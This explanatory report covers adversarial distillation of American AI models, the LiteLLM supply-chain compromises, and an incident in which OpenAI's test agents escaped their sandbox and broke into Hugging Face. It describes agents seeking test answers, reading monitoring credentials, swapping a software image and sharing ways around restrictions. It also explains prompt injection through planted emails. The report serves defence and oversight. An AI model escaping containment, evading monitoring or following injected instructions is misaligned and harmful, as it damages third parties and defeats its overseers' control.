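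The developer first chooses a skill, such as fixing software, and assembles prompts that require it. A typical set has about a million prompts, and getting good ones is often the hardest part, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves its responses. The most useful part of a response is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. Many American companies hide this reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. Distillers try to recover it with trick prompts, for example by asking the teacher to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

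Next, the developer removes duplicates and errors. It may collect several answers to each prompt and keep only those that pass a check, such as whether the code runs. The teacher can also clean data from other sources or grade the student's answers.

Finally, the developer trains the student to predict the saved text token by token. This copies habits along with skills, which is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. To be competitive, the student then needs extensive reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked. The student has to make those attempts itself, so its developer still needs a lot of computing power.

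Much distillation is legitimate. Developers distil their own models into smaller ones, as Google does to make Gemini Flash, and academics routinely distil commercial models for research, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, distinguishes "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). American companies have not always kept to authorized distillation. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he eventually answered "Partly", according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*.

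Unlike someone who steals a model's weights, a distiller gets only what the model reveals in its answers to their prompts, and still has to supply a base model, chips and engineers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a Georgetown University research centre, told senators that distillation can shorten or replace only some phases of training. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible because answers to coding prompts contain few refusals for the new model to learn from.

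### What the companies reported

Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that by early 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave detailed counts for three Chinese companies, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The token estimates below assume, as Lambert does, that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

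| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and from request metadata, the technical details attached to each request. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

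The three companies' shares of the total were far from even. DeepSeek's was probably smaller than the fine-tuning dataset for its R1 model, which contained an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, and Lambert expects it to have a negligible effect on the company's models. He thinks the amounts that Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve theirs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the total evenly and concludes that each share would exceed the R1 dataset "by orders of magnitude", but an even share would be only about 8 to 21 times as large.

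Google later reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

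### The joint advisory of September 8

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it.

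According to the agencies, the companies send requests through several channels at once, including ordinary APIs, cloud providers and aggregators that give users one connection to many models. If a provider blocks one channel, software automatically switches to another. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

Many requests pass through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where the requests come from. This is an established trade. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed over 50,000 transactions, and that another reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. One network Anthropic discovered ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

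Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists warning signs, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, a single subscription with the traffic of a large company, groups of accounts that act in sync, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

The agencies recommend three immediate actions:

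1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and act on them.
2. Subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that they gain less from them.
3. Share intelligence among model developers, cloud providers and aggregators, since each may see only part of a campaign.

### Problems with the evidence

The section on DeepSeek contains dates that can't all be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and nine of the twelve models came out after R1. Claude 3.7, for example, appeared in February 2025. GPT-5 appeared in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, both after the period the agencies give.

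DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions of both models, up to V3.2 in December 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. That would account for the nine later models but not for the mid-2025 end date. The agencies don't appear to have published a correction or an explanation.

The mistake also affects the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, and at most three of the twelve listed models existed when that model came out. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning for R1, but the list doesn't include o1, the reasoning model OpenAI was offering at the time.

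The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that only 37 days separated the two releases. The June access order took Fable 5 offline for about half of that time. Moonshot may well have collected the data, but it had very little time to use it, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

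Moonshot's list also has smaller oddities. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that people can use without a fraudulent account, and it counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although they are two names for the same model.

The general accusation is better supported than these details, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each found campaigns on their own systems. But nobody has published the server logs or training data that would let outsiders check. Outsiders also lack the evidence to check an October report by The Information, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models.

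The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the claim is only that Beijing is aware of the copying, not that it directs it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* says Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Officials therefore know about distillation in general, but they could promote it as a standard technique without knowing about fraudulent accounts.

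Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", as Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, though Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

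### Defences and honest customers

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers exploited most. Honest students and founders now face more checks too, and distillers can still buy verified accounts from resellers.

Monitoring works better, because resellers can disguise a customer's identity and location but still have to pass on the prompts. Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from hundreds of accounts, look suspicious even if each prompt usually looks innocent by itself. However, a legitimate company's AI agents may also work all night and send repetitive requests. Toner warns that many measures against distillation will wrongly flag ordinary commercial use.

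Even a detector with a low error rate can flag many honest customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 5 million accounts and 24,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 21,600 distiller accounts and nearly 24,900 honest ones.

Developers can also make hidden reasoning harder to collect. On its newest models, Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and lets only the account that produced it, or a linked account, use it again. If a distiller moves saved conversations to a new account after a ban, the system continues them without the reasoning. An honest customer who moves conversations between unlinked accounts may get a slower reply that uses more tokens. Hiding reasoning also hinders science, since some early research on reasoning models relied on Gemini's visible reasoning before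 Google hid it.

IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic said early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut distillers' data harvest by 90% to 99%. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Some distillers also reportedly switched to OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If so, the safeguards protected Anthropic's models but did not cut overall distillation by close to 90%.

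Altering answers is the most troubling defence. For suspected distillers, the agencies suggest limiting how deeply the model reasons, varying its style, having it reach correct answers by different routes, or switching to a weaker model without telling the customer. Another option is differential privacy, which here means adding controlled random noise to the model's outputs. This makes copying harder but can make the model less accurate.

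The Next Web objects that every false alarm leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. Unlike a wrongly banned customer, who can appeal, a programmer who is given a weaker model without being told may blame the resulting bugs on their own instructions or not notice them. Distillers are more likely to notice because, by the agencies' own account, they use sophisticated quality tests to detect such countermeasures.

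The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. This protects only those the provider recognises. An evaluator who uses an ordinary account to see what the public gets could test the wrong model. It would be fairer to ask suspected distillers for identification or slow their accounts openly, and to alter answers secretly only with strong evidence.

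Sharing intelligence would help providers build that evidence. If a distiller divides its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company sees only a fragment of the campaign. But Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts with model developers, and companies worry that sharing information could break antitrust or communications privacy law. CNAS proposes a common database of hashed prompts, which would let companies compare suspicious requests without revealing their contents. Ordinary hashes match only identical prompts, so the database would need a kind that produces similar hashes for similar prompts. Companies would also have to share flags cautiously, because one provider's mistake could make an honest customer lose access to all of them.

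### How much distillation explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese AI. CNAS adds that capable companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to keep paying for something that didn't work. These are reasons to think distillation helps, but they don't establish how much.

To measure the effect of distillation directly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS expects this to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could result from distillation or from a decision to concentrate on useful skills.

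Smaller experiments give a rough idea of how closely a student model can match its teacher. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the student scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3%, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. A student with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on the mathematics test and 33.8% on GPQA. These students were trained on R1's full reasoning, which a company distilling a closed model can't easily get.

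Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same GPQA scores without distillation would take several times as much computing power in pre-training, and that reaching the same mathematics scores would take hundreds of times as much or more. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so distillation could narrow that gap without closing it.

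Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and training on some teachers' answers makes a student worse. He thinks distillation is most useful when a company enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where American models are far ahead.

Lambert distils other companies' models for his own work and opposes broad restrictions on the practice, while Anthropic cites distillation in arguing for tighter chip controls. Toner, who has less at stake commercially, sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but doubts that this is the main reason they keep up. She also credits the inventiveness of Chinese engineers.

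The best way to test the agencies' view would be a lasting cut-off of distillers' access to every leading American model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the agencies are right, that lag should grow sharply after a cut-off. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, worse for independent start-ups than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

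### Whether distillation is theft

Current law gives only weak support for calling distillation theft, as officials and companies often do. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that copyright protects expression, not ideas or methods, and that a distiller studies a model's behaviour without copying its code or weights. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) also concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law.

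A trade secret claim is also difficult, because the developer sells the answers to anyone with an account. LawAI, a legal think tank, thinks such a claim is very unlikely to succeed on the facts AI companies have described. Mondaq's *Understanding AI distillation in the trade secret context* presents the opposing theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned and the developer has deliberately allowed only controlled access to it. That theory looks stronger for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers, because the developer has tried to keep the reasoning secret.

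Distillers often breach their contract with the provider, whose terms of service usually forbid using a model's outputs to build a competitor. LawAI warns that if every such breach counted as theft, the word would have no clear limits. By that standard, Musk's answer of "Partly" might be an admission of theft. American developers are also in an awkward position to complain about unauthorised training, because authors, artists and publishers are suing them for it, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

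Much therefore depends on how the distiller got access, as *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) also says. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under US law. Lambert would call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse", partly to protect researchers who distil models openly. These terms are more accurate than "theft", and "fraud" is better still when the distiller used a false identity or stolen credentials.

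Resellers of such credentials may be easier to prosecute than the AI companies they supply, but they are hard to reach. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

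## Securing models in deployment

Thieves can get the credentials they resell by breaking into software that a model's customers run. An attacker who takes over that software may be able to run up a customer's bills, read its data or act in its name without accessing the model's weights.

### What surrounds a running model

Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant for its staff. Serving software loads the model, sends it questions, and returns its answers. This software relies on packages, which are code that other people publish. The assistant uses other services through access keys, which work like passwords for programs. It also searches the bank's documents and uses tools to send emails or open support tickets. All of this software receives updates.

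| Part | What an attacker gains | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Users' questions, the model's answers and perhaps the weights | Network separation, fast repairs |
| Packages | The ability to run code with the application's permissions | Pinned versions with hashes, signatures, a delay before installing new releases |
| Access keys | Every service the key opens, at the owner's expense | Short-lived credentials, least privilege |
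| Connected data stores | Private documents, and a place to plant text for the model to read | Permissions that match those of the person asking, separate rights to read and write |
| Tools | Actions in the owner's name, such as payments or changes to code | Least privilege, spending limits, human approval |
| Update channels | A way to replace software or models on many machines at once | Signatures, staged updates, rollback |

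Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. With network separation, someone who takes over the software running a bank's AI assistant still can't reach the payroll system. In a staged update, the bank installs a new version on a few machines first and keeps the old version so it can roll back. Rolling back restores the old software but doesn't secure a key that has already been stolen.

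The bank also needs tamper-evident logs for every part. An intruder with administrator rights can delete records on the machine they control, so each machine should send its records to an append-only log on a separate system.

### LiteLLM, compromised twice

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application switch between models from different companies. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), LiteLLM often holds keys for several AI services at once. This makes it attractive to thieves.

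On March 24, 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package to PyPI, the main public library of packages for the Python programming language. The malicious versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. A researcher at the company FutureSearch raised the alarm after the package severely disrupted his computer, so quieter malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

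PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to the first report at 1 hour 19 minutes, and the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes. The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in that period, but the number of people affected was probably much lower because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

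The attackers got LiteLLM's publishing key through Trivy, a security scanner. Trivy's maker, Aqua, had already dealt with one break-in that month, but it replaced its keys over several days instead of all at once. Aqua thinks the attackers may have used an old key that still worked to steal the new ones.

The second compromise came on October 21. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach linked to that release.

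Pinning would have protected many users in both cases. A developer who pins a package records its exact version and hash in a lock file, and the installer then ignores newer releases and rejects altered copies. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned in March and fetched the latest version.

A developer who updated the lock file while a malicious release was available would still have installed the malware. PyPI therefore also recommends a "cooldown", such as refusing any release less than three days old. This would have blocked both malicious releases, which disappeared within three hours. But a cooldown also delays security fixes, and in April attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. Urgent fixes need an exception, which some update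 tools already make by default.

Signatures would not have helped in October, because the malicious version of LiteLLM had a genuine signature, just as a model poisoned before signing would. After the March attack, LiteLLM had adopted PyPI's short-lived publishing credentials, which replace permanent keys that a thief can use months later. But LiteLLM writes that its own release pipeline still "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

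The LiteLLM compromise began with a key that the company had accidentally published in May. The company noticed the mistake and removed the file containing the key, but didn't revoke it. In October, an attacker used the key to access an internal tool for running AI agents and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers could use stolen tokens to approve malicious packages as well as upload them. An approval step adds little security if the same stolen token can complete it. Requiring approval from a second person with a hardware key would be much stronger.

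Credentials that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the attacker tried them. But the October malware ran whenever Python started, so it could have kept collecting new ones on an infected machine. LiteLLM told users to change every password and key that an affected computer could reach.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into some of the machines that run its live service. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. At the time, the company didn't know who was responsible.

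Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes more serious access than the first announcements did. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

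The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not access most customer content. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), identifies five customer datasets that they accessed, all apparently connected to the test. The company reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and July 13. Most of them failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Defenders can notice failed attempts on that scale if their systems record refused requests as well as successful ones.

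Hugging Face noticed the break-in early in the week of July 13, about two days after the agents first reached its production systems. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the intrusion. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day. This change suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

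Investigators then tried to analyse the attack by sending the attacker's commands to commercial AI models, including Anthropic's, but safety filters blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, one of the Chinese companies that US agencies later accused of distillation. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test an open-weight model they can run themselves before they need it.

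### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to notice what its agents were doing. On July 17, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation, and on July 20 the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials.

There had been earlier signs. The technical report gives this sequence:

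- In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test but decided that the test could continue.
- On July 5, after an outage, investigators found that someone had taken over the internal server that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found.
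- On July 7, the hacking tests resumed. The next day, agents reached the internet through the same server, using a different flaw.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had treated the July 5 problem as a set of flaws to repair, but the server still connected supposedly isolated agents to the outside world. OpenAI has since removed the server from that research environment. High-risk agents now run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls.

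The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Monitoring is less reliable if an intruder can get the credentials that control it, so those credentials need to be stored separately from everything else.

In another incident, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's internal store with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program ran the substitute. A hash check would catch a swap like this.

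People disagree about how much the incident reveals about AI. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) sees it as an ordinary failure of isolation, because every agent could reach one shared component with network access. He argues that security engineers have known about this problem for decades and design modern sandboxes assuming that something will eventually escape.

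Horatau is right about the design, but the models' abilities mattered too. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models found several previously unknown flaws and did much of the work within 13 hours. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks, as Business Standard reported. Many companies have a shared server like OpenAI's that has never caused trouble, and attackers with similar models would find its weaknesses much sooner.

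### Why a breach at a host matters downstream

An attacker who can alter files on a host like Hugging Face could reach every organisation that downloads them. If a model has a million downloads a month, a doctored copy would reach about 2,800 downloaders in two hours and more than 130,000 in four days. It might also stay up much longer than the LiteLLM malware, because a backdoor in a model's weights doesn't crash computers.

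Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. But the agents got partway to changing that software by modifying a private code repository and proposing a change, which started an automated build. Nobody merged or released the change. Requiring separate approval before release prevents an intruder who can edit code from sending it to users.

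Users' credentials are another weak point. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset, and the accounts they belonged to could change files on the site. A thief with such a token could replace the user's models without breaking into Hugging Face. Hosts can scan for exposed tokens and cancel them, and users who don't need to upload files can create read-only tokens.

Anyone who downloads models can reduce their dependence on the host by recording the hash of the version they tested, refusing any other version, and checking the publisher's signature.

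### How agents widen the exposure

An agent chooses its actions partly from the text it reads, so an attacker may be able to redirect it by planting a malicious instruction in an email or web page. The attacker can then use the agent's permissions without stealing a password. An ordinary program follows its code, so an attacker usually has to break in or find a flaw before misusing its permissions.

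Agents are also useful largely because of their permissions. An assistant that can read a person's email, search company files and send messages saves more time than one that can only answer questions. But with those permissions, an instruction planted in an email could make the assistant find a confidential file and send it to a stranger. Removing any one of the three permissions would block that particular theft, so a company might let an agent read outside email or confidential files, but not both in the same session.

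An agent can cause harm even without an attacker. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider and limiting what it can do. In practice, each agent needs its own identity, credentials and log. Many of OpenAI's research agents had shared one credential for the package server. A shared credential makes it harder to tell which agent did what, and cancelling it cuts off every agent that uses it.

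The Hugging Face breach shows how narrow credentials can limit an attacker's access. One agent obtained temporary credentials that let it read information about a single machine. When it tried to use them to list other resources and read stored secrets, the system blocked it. The agents also found much broader credentials, which gave them administrator-level access.

### Broad and narrow access compared

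Suppose an online shop with 200,000 customers uses an agent to answer emails and issue refunds. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. Staff notice after two and a half hours, which is about how long the first LiteLLM attack lasted.

In the broad version, the agent has a permanent key that can read every customer's record, refund any amount and email anyone. If it reads 100 records a second, it can copy the whole database in about 33 minutes. If it also issues a $100 refund every ten seconds, it will have paid out $90,000 by the time staff notice.

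In the narrow version, the shop's software issues a new credential for each email. The credential expires after 15 minutes and lets the agent read only the sender's record, refund up to $50 and reply only to the sender.

| Damage from one malicious email | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records exposed | 200,000 | 1 |
| Money lost | $90,000 | $50 |
| People the agent can email | Anyone | The sender |
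| How long a stolen credential works | Until staff revoke it | Up to 15 minutes |

A filter for malicious emails is a poor substitute for limiting the model's access. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails and the filter catches 99% of them, ten still get through, and one is enough to compromise the database if the model has broad access.

The narrow version also has weaknesses. If the same 1,000 emails all succeeded, the shop could lose $50,000 in small refunds, so it also needs a daily limit, perhaps $500, above which a person must approve further payments. The shop must also confirm who sent each email before issuing the credential, or an attacker could open another customer's record by forging that customer's address.

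Narrow access makes some tasks slower or impossible, and OpenAI's investigation found that agents may react badly to that. In its hacking test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on an improvised message board where the agents shared ways around their restrictions. During training, agents also probed their surroundings more often when the tools they expected were missing or broken. An agent therefore needs an acceptable way to report that it can't finish a task. Its limits also have to be enforced by systems it can't change, since an instruction to stay within them may not be enough.

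In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, the models were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. If an agent would otherwise attack such systems once in 1,000 runs, a company that runs it a million times could expect about ten attempts instead of 1,000, and would still need its network controls to stop them.

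## What the joint government advisories recommend

The cyber security agencies of five countries recommend giving each AI agent its own identity, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. They do so in a joint advisory, which is security guidance that several government agencies publish together, normally without legal force. The advisory is part of a series that began in 2023.

### Five documents, 2023 to 2026

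Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the American agency CISA led the first document, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which covers an AI system's whole life. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands on the parts about installing and running a finished system. The May 2025 data sheet covers training data. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in systems that control machinery, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers AI agents.

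| Date | Signatories | Intended readers | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 23 agencies from 18 countries | Companies that provide AI systems, including those that build on other companies' models | Treat security as a core requirement from design to operation |
| April 2024 | 7 agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Organisations that run models developed by others | Secure the surrounding systems, check the model before use and isolate the weights |
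| May 2025 | 6 agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Organisations that use AI daily, such as defence contractors | Verify where data came from and who changed it |
| December 2025 | 9 agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK | Operators of critical infrastructure | Keep people responsible for safety and be able to run without AI |
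| May 2026 | 6 agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Organisations that design, build, deploy or operate agents | Restrict agents' access and start with low-risk tasks |

Since 2023 the series has mostly come from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Canada did not sign the May 2025 sheet, but it probably had no objection to the content, since it has co-signed two later documents that recommend the sheet.

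France, Japan and South Korea each signed one advisory in 2023, and the Netherlands signed one in December 2025. Germany is the only country outside the Five Eyes to have signed two. Taiwan has signed none of the five, although it is essential to the supply of AI chips.

Governments also cooperate through bodies such as the G7, whose cyber security working group has published a paper on AI component inventories. CISA considers the minimum contents of an inventory to be the same for AI as for other software, and refers readers to the G7 paper for possible additions. The agencies also recommend baseline AI security requirements from ETSI, a European standards body, which they cited as a technical specification in December 2025 and as a full European standard by May 2026.

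### What a signature commits an agency to

The NCSC wrote the 2023 guidelines with CISA, "in cooperation with" industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries. It is unclear how much each of the 21 contributed. According to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, agencies from 17 other countries agreed to "endorse and co-seal" the guidelines. Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) also describes them as a British-led product that Singapore endorsed. The May 2026 guidance, by contrast, lists all six agencies as co-authors.

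Companies also help write the advisories. Seventeen outside organisations contributed to the 2023 guidelines, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They know the technology better than most governments do, but they were also helping to write advice about their own security. The companies named as contributors in December 2025 were the oil company BP and five sellers of network or security products. Those five could profit if infrastructure operators follow the advice to monitor AI systems more closely.

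Signing these documents commits an agency to very little. "All actions taken under this document are voluntary," the agencies wrote in December 2025. They offer the 2023 and 2024 texts "as is", and the 2024 text also disclaims warranties. The signatories do not promise in any of these documents to follow the advice on their own systems, inspect companies or spend money. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W did commit the NCSC and CISA, but not the other signatories, to reviewing the 2023 guidelines regularly.

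### The 2023 guidelines

The guidelines contain 17 recommendations, grouped into secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The main idea is that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of everyone who builds on or uses them, because users usually can't see enough of the system to judge the risks themselves. Providers should therefore make the safest settings the default, warn users about remaining risks, and give them audit logs at no extra charge.

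The agencies' advice on staff training and incident plans is general security advice. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidance "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security precepts. Other recommendations are more specific to AI. The agencies want developers to publish hashes or signatures of their model files and datasets, including checkpoints, as soon as training finishes. They also warn that model files from other companies can run malicious code, and advise users to scan and isolate them.

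### Running somebody else's model

The NSA intended the April 2024 guidance for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, according to its press release (NSA (2024)). The guidance applies to organisations that run a model on their own premises or in a private cloud, but not to the many that use an AI service run by someone else.

Suppose a defence contractor wants to run an outside company's model on its own servers. The agencies' advice has three parts.

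**Securing the environment.** The contractor makes the person responsible for its cyber security responsible for the model's security too. It gets a threat model from the developer, which is a description of how someone might attack the system and where it is weak. It then prepares an isolated environment for the model, with a firewall that allows only connections on an approved list.

**Protecting the system.** Before the contractor runs the model on its main network, staff move the files to a separate development zone, where they check signatures and hashes, scan for malicious code and test the model. They archive an encrypted copy of each release and store the keys elsewhere, so that a thief who reaches the archive can't read it. Once the model is running, they log its inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors.

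For operating and maintaining an AI system, the advisories recommend that administrators log in with more than a password and from dedicated workstations. Outside experts should try to break in before the system goes live. Staff should watch for frequent or repetitive queries, which may mean that somebody is probing the model. They should also repeat the full evaluation before switching to a new version. In a serious incident, they need to be able to cut all incoming connections at once or return to the last version known to be good.

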